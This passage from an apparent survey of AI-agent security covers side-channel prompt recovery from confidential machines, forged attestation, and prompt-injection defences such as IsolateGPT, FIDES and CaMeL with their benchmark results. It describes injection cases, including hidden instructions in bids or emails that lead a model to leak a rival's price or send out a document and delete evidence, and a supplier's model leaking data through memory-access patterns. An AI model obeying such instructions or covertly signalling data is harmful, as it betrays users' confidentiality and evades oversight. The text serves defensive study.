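The paper reports 4.08% for the last row, but the times it lists work out to 4.9%. Both are below its headline figure of 5.15%. Time spent in the model alone rose most in the GPT-2 chatbot, by 6.57%. The chatbot's total query time rose by less because the ordinary processes spent over a second outside the model, compared with a few hundredths of a second in AgenTEE.

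Answers that take between one and a half and eight minutes are too slow for a phone assistant. Abdollahi and colleagues expect much shorter times on current phone processors, and a planned extension to CCA would let a Realm use a graphics processor. The percentage overheads might then change, since a fixed overhead that is negligible in a four-minute answer could be noticeable in a two-second one. The tests covered only the exchange between agent and model, so they did not measure the overhead of adding the third-party applications.

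### Prompts recovered from an Intel confidential machine

The threat models of MICA and AgenTEE exclude timing and microarchitectural channels, which are signals from inside the processor, such as which data its cache holds. Little CCA hardware is available, so the best evidence of what these channels can reveal comes from Intel's TDX.

In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered users' prompts from a confidential machine that was running a language model. The leak occurs before the model runs, when a program called a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens and looks up each one in a table of the model's vocabulary. Memory encryption hides the table's contents, but the text determines which parts of the table the program reads. The host can learn enough about these reads to work out the text, because it manages the machine's memory and shares the processor's caches with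 it. Tokenizing usually happens on the main processor, so a protected graphics processor does not prevent the leak.

The researchers tried the attack on 500 questions from a public dataset, and the victim processed each question only once. They scored each result by similarity:

similarity = 1 − *d*(*P*, *P′*) / max(|*P*|, |*P′*|)

Here *P* is the real prompt, *P′* is the recovered text, and *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other. If a 60-character question is recovered with five wrong characters, the score is 1 − 5/60, or about 92%. In a second test, they tried to recover details from 500 invented personal profiles.

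| Result | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity over 500 questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly | 287 | 316 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |
| Profiles with all card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

In the first test, a second language model cleaned up the recovered text before scoring. The second test used the raw output, so a card number counted only if it appeared exactly. The second test is more worrying for a spy, because a few wrong letters in a question rarely matter, but a card number is useless unless complete.

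The attacker must control the host, including the hypervisor, but does not need physical access. Confidential computing is meant to protect against this kind of attacker. The attacker also has to know the model's vocabulary, which is usually public even when the weights are secret, and send prepared prompts to the service beforehand. For Llama this preparation took about six hours, and the attacker would have to repeat it whenever the program restarted. The victim was a test program in a virtual machine with one processor core. A server that handles many users at once would probably give a noisier signal.

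A user would be unlikely to notice the attack, since tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma. Hornetz and colleagues found the weakness in all three generations of Intel server processor they examined. They did not test AMD's equivalent or Arm CCA, and they say their particular techniques depend on Intel's hardware. In November 2025, they informed Intel and six companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for AI, including Apple, Microsoft and OpenAI.

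### Who has to close the channel

In its security announcement *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responds that software inside the protected machine can mitigate this type of attack if developers follow its guidance. Hornetz and colleagues partly agree. They replaced the tokenizer's table with an oblivious one, in which every lookup produces the same pattern of memory reads. Each lookup became 52 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds per token, far less time than the model needs to answer a short prompt. *OTRO* (2026) explores a similar defence. Hornetz and colleagues add that removing the cache signals altogether would require changes to the hardware.

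Protecting the tokenizer leaves the rest of the program exposed. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) assumed that the operator had already fixed a known leak in how the model looks up tokens, and looked for another in the model's calculations. Some programs run a model faster by skipping the neurons that a token does not activate. Which neurons they skip depends on the text, and the host can observe which weights the program reads. From 100 neurons in the first layer, the researchers reconstructed both prompts and answers with a BLEU score above 0.95. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and 1 is a perfect match.

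This second attack slowed the model by only 3.7% to 7.2% and did not require the attacker to send it any prompts. The attacker did need a copy of the model's weights, but the attack still worked when the victim had fine-tuned the model with a private adapter. The target was PowerInfer, which runs models on the main processor and skips neurons in this way. A program that calculates every neuron would not leak through the same route, but it would lose the speed gained by skipping.

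Intel strengthened TDX against attacks that run a victim one instruction at a time, but *TDXploit* by Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues describes an attack that defeats the new protection. Forough and colleagues list leakage during text generation among six open problems for confidential AI.

Intel's reply is reasonable for a council that writes or chooses its own software, since the council can install an oblivious tokenizer. It does not help much under MICA's threat model, in which the model's supplier may want to leak the data and cannot be relied on to install a fix. Hornetz and colleagues assumed a victim that did not cooperate with the host. A hostile supplier could build a model that leaks data by reading its own memory in a pattern agreed with the host beforehand, and the host would not need hours of preparation. Hunt and colleagues acknowledged that Ryoan has the same weakness.

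In the council's workflow, the model could therefore signal the contents of a sealed bid while obeying its policy, because reading its own memory uses no declared channel and does not pass control to the host. MICA might weaken the signal, since its firmware locks the Realm's memory layout when it checks the policy and can block the exceptions that a missing page would raise. Hornetz and colleagues propose a similar lock for TDX. The cache would remain as a channel, and Al Sadi and colleagues suggest combining MICA with other defences against such channels.

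### Physical access and forged attestation

The attacks on TDX above need only software. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed what an attacker can do with physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. They built a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Theirs used second-hand parts costing under $1,000, which a hobbyist could assemble with tweezers and a soldering iron.

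The recordings are useful because the encryption is deterministic. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text until the key changes, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues say the design changed because SGX needed to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

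On recent Intel servers, researchers extracted the secret key that certifies a machine's attestation, even though Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date and trusted. With that key, they could sign attestation reports for machines that had no protection. They also passed off the attestation of an Nvidia graphics processor in another computer as coming from their own machine, which let them run an unprotected AI service that passed both the Intel and Nvidia checks. On a recent AMD server, they extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

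A forged report is a broader failure than a leaked prompt. An attacker who can sign false reports could describe the gateway and confined model the council expects, and the council would then release the key and send its bids to an ordinary computer. MICA's group report would fail in the same way if someone extracted its signing key. Chuang and colleagues tested Intel and AMD servers. Whether future Arm machines would resist such attacks depends on how their makers encrypt memory.

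The vendors do not intend to fix this. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and says that such physical attacks remain out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation because its protection was never meant to cover physical attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change how its existing processors encrypt memory.

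This position is defensible for a large cloud provider, whose data centres have guards and locked racks. *TEE Anchor* makes the same point, noting that somebody has to install the device on the machine. The position is much weaker where customers use a TEE to avoid having to trust the machine's owner. Chuang and colleagues found several blockchain services that let anyone join with a computer in any location, as long as it passed attestation. The operator of such a computer has physical access to it and a motive to attack it.

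*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that users have to assess a machine's physical setting separately from its attestation. Intel gives similar advice, and says that a platform's owner can show which machines it controls by identifying their attestation certificates. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or to accept only listed processors. Either approach requires the customer to trust the cloud company's guards, although the aim was to avoid trusting the company.

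A list of guarded locations does not suit AgenTEE, because its Realms run on a device the user carries. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, but they say that a malicious user may control the device, and that user would have full physical access to it. The device that Chuang and colleagues built fits server memory, so their result does not show that a phone would be as easy to attack.

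## IsolateGPT: separating applications that share a language model

Encrypted memory and attested channels protect a model's data from the machine's operator and from undeclared components, but they do not separate applications that use the same model. For example, an agent may have a calendar, a file store and a mail tool, and the text that all three return goes into the model's context, which is everything the model receives as input.

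### How a shared context leaks data

An agent program works in a loop. It starts a list of messages with its own instructions and the user's request, and passes the list to the model. When the model outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the list, and passes the whole list to the model again. Text from the first tool is therefore still in the input when the model generates a call to the fifth.

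Suppose the council lets one model read all the bids and visit each bidder's website to check the bidder's details. The first bidder's price stays in the context while the model reads the second bid. If the second bid contains a hidden instruction to include the lowest price so far in the next web request, the model may send the rival's price to the second bidder's site. The council declared every connection involved, and although a proxy could check the request's address, its rules do not cover which document the text came from.

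Operating systems dealt with a similar problem by running each program as a separate process whose memory other programs cannot read. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, looked for an equivalent in four open-source agents that run on a user's own machine and can install third-party add-ons, called skills. Each was the most popular project of its type. OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent, IronClaw prioritizes security, Nanobot is designed to have a small codebase, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox.

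The researchers first checked four agents for nine protections that operating systems use. None of them deliberately isolated processes. Tools that ran one after another shared one context, and were separated only by accident, when an agent summarised its context to save space.

They then tried 16 attacks on each agent in a virtual machine, which they restored to the same clean state before every run. A kernel monitor recorded whether each attack had its intended effect, such as writing to a protected file. An attack counted as successful if it worked once in three attempts. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, 11 on NemoClaw, and seven each on IronClaw and Nanobot.

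NemoClaw's network rules did little to isolate users, skills and memory from one another. It was the only agent that refused to fetch an arbitrary web address, but all five attacks on this isolation succeeded against it. Most of these attacks went through files and session records, so the finding about the shared context itself is based on the design review. A stronger model helped some agents more than others. With GPT-5.5, 11 of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw failed, though the researchers did not refine the attacks for the new model. With the same model, IronClaw returned another user's secret only in redacted form, but the other six attacks that had worked on it still succeeded.

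### A hub, and a spoke for each application

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each application its own context. An application, or app, is a third-party add-on for a language-model assistant, made up of a plain-language description and usually a web interface that carries out its tasks. A central program called the hub receives the user's requests. Each app runs in its own process, called a spoke, with its own model instance and memory. Spokes can exchange messages only through the hub, in a fixed format and with the user's permission.

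The hub and the spokes each have an operator, which is ordinary code that passes messages, while language models do the planning. Because the operator is not a language model, an instruction hidden in a message cannot redirect it.

Wu and colleagues assume that the model and the system hosting it are trustworthy, though open to prompt injection, and that the apps are not. In the prototype, every model call went to GPT-4 through OpenAI's online interface, so the instances had separate contexts but OpenAI received all the text. IsolateGPT does not protect an app from its own input. A malicious email can still mislead the email app, but the design is meant to keep the damage inside that app's spoke.

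### One request that needs two applications

Suppose a user asks the assistant to email John Doe the annual report from a cloud drive.

1. The hub's planner, a language model, reads the request, the earlier conversation and the descriptions of the installed apps. It chooses the email app as the main app and the drive app as a helper.
2. The hub's operator finds any stored data the email app will need, asks the user for permission to share it, and starts the email spoke.
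3. The email spoke's model makes its own plan and finds that it needs a file. It has a list of functions the system supports, but the list does not reveal which apps are installed.
4. The spoke's operator asks the hub for the function. With the user's permission, the hub returns the required format for the request and the reply, and a temporary identifier in place of the drive app's name.
5. The email spoke sends its request in that format, and the hub passes it to the drive spoke once the user agrees.
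6. The drive spoke checks the format, fetches the file and returns it through the hub, again with the user's permission.
7. The user approves the finished email, because IsolateGPT requires consent for any irreversible action.

| Part | What it can read | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | The request, records of past conversations with every app, all app descriptions | Files in the drive that no app has returned |
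| Email spoke | The request, the data the hub shared, its own history, the report | Other files, and other apps' descriptions and histories |
| Drive spoke | The message asking for the file, its own history and files | The inbox and the email being written |

This email can require five permissions. Users can reduce the number by granting permission for a session or permanently, except for irreversible actions. Wu and colleagues also suggest that spokes could check simple types of data, such as dates, integers and web addresses, without involving the user. That is reasonable for integers, which have little room for a secret or an instruction, but a web address can contain a long string of arbitrary text and so can be harmful even when its format is correct.

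The researchers tested IsolateGPT with a malicious email that told the model to send out a sensitive document from the drive and then delete the evidence. They ran the same attack on VanillaGPT, a system they built with the same features but one shared context. The attack worked in VanillaGPT and removed its traces. In IsolateGPT, the email spoke had to ask the hub for access to the drive, and the attack failed because the user refused.

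To help the user decide, the hub compares each such request with the plan it made at the start. If the plan did not include the other app, the permission prompt includes a warning. This check is weaker when the user did ask for something from the drive. A hidden instruction to fetch a different file would then involve only expected apps, so the user might have to notice the wrong file name without any warning.

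### Attacks, task results and delay

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks. They took 1,054 from InjecAgent, an existing set of prompt-injection tests, and added 544 in which an app tries to steal data from the assistant's memory. The ranges in the table cover the different kinds of harm or data within each group.

| Aim of the attack | Cases | Succeeded in VanillaGPT | Reached a permission prompt in IsolateGPT |
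|---|---|---|---|
| Make another app do harm | 510 | 10–29% | 0–9% |
| Steal another app's data | 544 | 33–36% | 14–19% |
| Steal data from the assistant's memory | 544 | 2–6% | 0–5% |
| All | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

Many attacks failed in both systems because GPT-4 recognised them and did not comply. In IsolateGPT, every approval prompt that an attack triggered carried a warning. The researchers assumed that users would refuse when warned, but they did not test this with users. If a user had approved everything, about 121 attacks could have gone ahead. The researchers also did not report how often legitimate requests triggered warnings, and frequent false warnings would teach users to ignore them.

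Isolation did not make the assistant worse at its tasks. In a test of 103 queries from the LangChain toolkit, the assistant completed the same number of tasks with and without isolation: all 40 that used one or more separate apps, and 20 of the 21 in which apps had to exchange data. These tasks were simple. In one set, the assistant had to type a given string using apps that each typed a single letter.

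The delay was under 30% for about three quarters of the queries, but at least 124% for the slowest tenth and at least 180% for the slowest twentieth.

| Type of query | Number | VanillaGPT | IsolateGPT | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Apps that exchange data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

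The headline figure makes the design look somewhat better than it is, because four in ten of the queries needed no app. Multi-component workflows, which isolation is meant for, took roughly twice as long. Most of the extra time went on the spokes' planning and on retrieving data from memory. In a sample of a tenth of the queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. Newer models would shorten all these times, but each spoke would still have to plan separately. The tests started every spoke from scratch, so a system that kept its spokes running would lose less time.

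### A hub that reads what the apps write

The design depends on the hub's judgement, and *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) showed that apps can influence it. The hub's planner relies on descriptions written by the apps' developers, which Wu and colleagues assume somebody has vetted. Li and colleagues also found that the apps' raw output reaches a model in the hub that decides what to do next. A malicious app could use either route to keep a competing app out of the plan, stop a task early or change what the user was told about the other app's results. Separate spokes do not prevent this, because text from different apps still comes together in the hub.

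Their own system, ACE, makes its plan from the user's request alone, before considering any installed app. It then matches the steps to apps, checks that the plan respects the user's rules on data flows, and runs each app in isolation. An app's output can no longer change the order of steps. This makes ACE less flexible, because the plan must anticipate what the apps might return.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and listed IsolateGPT among five that propose isolation designs. It found that researchers had almost never tested such designs and access-control systems against each other on the same benchmark, which makes it hard to judge how separate contexts compare with other defences.

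### When the approving component is compromised

If a hub can be misled, something else has to check the actions it approves. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests such a check in a pipeline with four components. A supervisor passes each task along in a fixed order, a researcher retrieves and summarises documents, a validator approves or rejects the task, and an executor carries it out on a database of emails. The researcher and the validator are language models.

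The experiment included 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, each run three times under each of three conditions. The baseline used honest documents. In the second condition, "memory poisoning", a compromised routine replaced the validator and wrote a forged approval into the state that all four components share. In the third, "agent hijacking", the researcher retrieved a document containing a false claim that someone had already approved the task.

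The executor could make two checks before any tool call. The first verifies a token that the approver signed with a secret key, much as components in Rajagopalan and Rao's design sign their tool calls. The token is valid for one task and one set of resources, and it works only once. The second check applies an independent policy, which allows or rejects the proposed action based only on the action itself and the resources it would touch.

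| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Unsafe tasks where the attack bypassed review | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

Under memory poisoning, the validator stayed compromised throughout, but no unsafe task ran with both checks on. The researchers then tested each check alone, assuming that the attacker had the signing key. Every unsafe task ran with only the token check, as with no checks, while none ran with only the policy check. A compromised approver can sign a bad approval, so a valid signature proves who approved the action but not that the action is allowed. The policy check never reads the approver's message or the retrieved document, so neither can change its decision. Tokens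 may still stop an attacker without the key, but the experiment did not test this.

The main policy came from the same labels that the researchers used to grade the results, so the zeros were nearly guaranteed. They repeated the test with a hand-written list of permitted actions that did not use the labels, and again no unsafe task ran, but the same team had written both the list and the tasks. They compared the two checks only once, on 60 tasks.

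The hijacking results provide little evidence about how well either check works, because the validator rejected every unsafe task despite the false approvals. The false approvals also made it block about half of the legitimate tasks. Adding another model to remove them before the validator read the text reduced that share to 7.4%. The validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, and the executor's checks stopped them all. Subtler false approvals might have misled the validator more often.

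In the council's workflow, a policy that allowed mail only to the official in charge would block a message to a bidder, even if the model had approved it. It would still allow a false summary sent to that official.

### Users as the last check

In IsolateGPT the user makes the final check, which works only if users read the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

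Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing prompts with that automated check, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. The effect is still large enough to matter. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. An assistant like IsolateGPT might therefore get more careful answers by showing the hub's whole plan once than by asking five times about a single email.

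*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the action would do. A long record of approvals is also an unreliable guide to what users want. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust.

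Warnings do not necessarily solve this. All five IsolateGPT researchers also worked on *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which about 200 participants decided what data an imagined assistant could share. Every question warned them that the assistant might ask for unnecessary data. When it did, participants agreed to share the data 78% of the time if they thought it was necessary and 38% of the time if they thought it was unnecessary. They were more careful with sensitive details such as Social Security numbers. The researchers also trained a model to predict each person's decisions, and it was right 85.1% of the time.

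Narrower permissions limit how much access a careless approval can give. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) lets a user allow an agent to create a calendar event on one date without giving it access to the rest of the calendar. The system enforces permissions exactly as granted and relies on the user to grant the right ones.

### Data the user has already approved

A user can also approve every step correctly and still get a forbidden result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction makes it copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, but the problem lies in how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

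The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject such requests, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
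| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. The gain from the final statement is less certain, because the results were consistent with no difference between the last two rows. Even the best prompt let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and answers took twice as long as with the shortest prompt. When the researchers used their monitor to block actions automatically, unsafe results for one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

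IsolateGPT attaches no restrictions to data after the user approves a transfer. Once the email app has the annual report, it can keep the report in its memory for later requests. IsolateGPT limits an app's network traffic to the app's own web domain, but that domain may belong to the developer. A user who has permanently allowed the app to send data there has in effect also allowed it to send the report. Ryoan's labels would keep the app confined after it received the file, and a similar label on each piece of text could track its source even when several tools share one context.

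## FIDES: tracking where data came from when a model mixes it

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the data goes anywhere. Ryoan's labels track confidentiality, or whose secrets the data may contain. Systems for agents add integrity labels, which record whether an outsider could have written or altered the data, because an agent that reads an attacker's text may act on it.

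### Joining labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) writes a label as a pair. One half is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the other can be a list of the people who may read the data. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which keeps the restrictions of both. The result is untrusted if either source is untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read it.

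Suppose Ana, the council's official, asks an agent to compare a bid with the budget and email the result. Ben is the finance officer and Cal is the bidder.

| Item | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | T | everyone |
| Budget estimate | T | Ana, Ben |
| Cal's bid | U | Ana, Cal |

The comparison draws on all three items, so its label is

(T, everyone) ⊔ (T, {Ana, Ben}) ⊔ (U, {Ana, Cal})
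= (T ⊔ T ⊔ U, everyone ∩ {Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, Cal})
= (U, {Ana}).

The email tool can have two rules. The trust rule allows a call only if everything that led to it is trusted. The secrecy rule allows a call only if every recipient may read the contents.

| Email | Trust rule | Secrecy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison to Ana | fails | passes |
| Comparison to Ben | fails | fails, because Ben may not read the bid |
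| Comparison to Cal | fails | fails, because Cal may not read the budget |
| Budget to Ben, before the agent reads the bid | passes | passes |

If the policy requires both rules, even Ana cannot receive the comparison. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) accepts either rule for tools that send data out, so Ana would get her email and Cal would not. Accepting either rule would also let Ana have the agent send the budget to an outside accountant before it read any bids. The accountant is not on the budget's list, but only trusted text led to the call, so no bidder could have caused it.

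The secrecy rule alone does not stop prompt injection, because a hidden instruction could still make the agent send an email, though only to people who may read its contents. The rule also prevents leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not allowed to see the figures, has asked about them. A reply that draws on both emails has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own.

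### Why a language model raises every label

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow each variable. If the program reads both the bid and the budget but prints only the budget, the output can keep the budget's label. A language model processes its whole context together, so its reply may depend on any part of it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's action comes with no record of which inputs caused it, so a defence has to infer this from the network's execution. The safe choice is to give the reply the join of all the labels in the context.

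The reply then becomes part of the context, so the label can only get stricter. Once the agent has read Cal's bid, everything it writes is labelled (U, {Ana}). If Ana then asks it to email Ben about lunch, both rules block the message, although it contains nothing from the bid. Researchers call this label creep, or over-labelling. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labelling smaller parts of the context, for example by the website each passage came from. This makes the input labels more precise, but the output may still mix the inputs.

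### How FIDES keeps the context clean

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps restricted data out of the main model's context for as long as possible. Ordinary code outside the model stores the labels, computes their joins and checks every tool call against the policy, so the model can propose calls but cannot change a label or skip a check.

When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as "#read_emails_0". It hides only the parts that would raise the label, so the model may see the date a mail server put on a message while the subject and body stay hidden. The model can use the variable's name in a later tool call, and FIDES inserts the contents just before the call runs. Each argument keeps its own label, so a policy can require that the recipient of an email come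 from trusted text while allowing an untrusted body.

This is enough to forward an email but not to summarise one. To get a summary, the main model can send the variable and a question to a quarantined model, a second model with no tools. The answer goes into a new variable with the joined label. The software developer Simon Willison proposed this division of work in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern.

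Some tasks also require the main model to learn something about the hidden data before it can choose the next step. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES can do this in five steps:

1. The agent reads the emails into a variable.
2. The quarantined model reports whether any of them requests a meeting, and may answer only yes or no.
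3. The main model opens that answer.
4. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a second variable.
5. The main model calls the calendar tool with the second variable.

The software running the quarantined model enforces the restriction in step 2 through constrained decoding, which prevents the model from choosing any token that would break the required format. FIDES adds the format to the label, ranking yes-or-no answers lowest, choices from a fixed list higher, and free text highest. A policy can then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer affect a consequential action, because a single bit cannot carry an instruction.

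An attacker can still influence that bit and the free text in the second variable. A malicious email could make the quarantined model answer yes and report a false meeting. Text in Cal's bid could likewise make its summary more flattering, but it could not add a recipient, because the main model chooses the recipient and never reads the bid.

If a short answer is not enough, the main model can open the whole variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label, so later calls may be blocked.

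Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the models and the tools are honest, so a tool like the fake Postmark package is outside their threat model. Their formal guarantee also covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the secrets behind its choices. Ruling this out too would in effect stop an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

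### CaMeL: writing the program before reading the data

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues took a stricter approach in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, writes the whole program for a task before any model reads untrusted data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. For Ana's request, the plan could look like this:

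```
bid    = read_file("cal_bid")
budget = read_file("budget")
result = ask_quarantined_model("Compare the price with the budget", bid, budget)
send_email(to="Ana", body=result)
```

Nothing in the bid can change this program, but if the plan took the recipient's address from the bid, Cal could still choose who received the email. CaMeL's interpreter therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags whenever the plan calls a tool.

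According to Kolluri and colleagues, the main difference between CaMeL and FIDES is that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the model open a variable and accept a stricter label. If Ana asked the agent to do everything on her to-do list, CaMeL could not write the program without knowing what was on the list.

A fixed program may still contain branches, and an attacker can influence which one it takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the design to agents that operate a screen, calls this branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The plan includes a step for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent follows the advertisement to the attacker's site without departing from the plan.

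CaMeL's tracking also has a gap, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) attributes to the interpreter. Suppose a plan sets "accepted" to true and changes it to false only if the bid says it is late. Otherwise the program skips the change, and "accepted" may keep its trusted label even though its value depended on the bid. The paper's extension of CaMeL to several agents has the same gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a formal language for describing agents and proves that, in this language, changing untrusted data can never change a value labeled trusted. An implementation would have to follow the language's rules exactly to get that guarantee.

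### What AgentDojo measures

Researchers usually test these systems on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from simulated applications. Its first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals across four environments. The office workspace has 40 of the tasks, Slack (a messaging service) has 21, travel has 20 and banking has 16. One user task is to pay a bill described in a file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases, in which the attacker's instruction appears in data the agent reads.

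AgentDojo reports the share of tasks an agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the share of cases in which the attacker succeeds. It uses ordinary code to check the final state of the applications, because an injected instruction that fooled the agent might also fool a model acting as judge.

Costa and colleagues ran GPT-4o, now an old model, on a version of AgentDojo with 36 attacker goals. The percentages below are the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column counts successful attacks in a separate test, excluding cases the researchers judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly.

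| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, checks off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Across all environments, weighted by task count, the unprotected agent completed about 82% of tasks. Adding label checks cut that to about 41% because of label creep. FIDES with checks completed about 52%, so hiding data in variables recovered roughly a quarter of the loss. In the Travel environment, checks did not lower the ordinary agent's completion rate, because many of the tools there may run on untrusted data as long as no secret leaks.

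A stronger model used the variables better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with checks on, and it came within 6.3 percentage points of the ordinary agent across all tasks with checks off. Many of the remaining failures were intended. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. Outside a benchmark, somebody has to guess which fields an attacker might reach. The count also leaves out attacks that changed the text of an answer without redirecting the agent or leaking a secret, such as one that produced a false summary of Cal's bid. The tests did not use constrained decoding, because few AgentDojo tasks needed it,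 so they provide no evidence about the yes-or-no answers.

CaMeL's results differ between studies. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that it completed a high share of AgentDojo tasks and that almost no attacks succeeded. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that its own system, ELBA, completed about twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies. ELBA lets a model that has read untrusted data keep using tools, within the limits of its label. Both systems resisted all 105 Slack attacks even with their policies switched off, so those attacks can no longer be used to measure what the policies add.

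### Counting approvals as well as tasks

A protected agent that stops at every forbidden call will look worse than an unprotected one that never stops. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair, because real products ask the user before consequential actions. They counted how many approvals each agent would need, and how many AgentDojo tasks it could complete without any. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

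| Agent | Approvals needed across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the model which labels and policies apply and requiring it to justify opening a variable. Under FIDES, the model discovers the rules by breaking them. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

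Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals, but the user then vouches for the whole email, including any line they overlooked. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would stop every harmful action, which is optimistic because volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved many unsafe requests.

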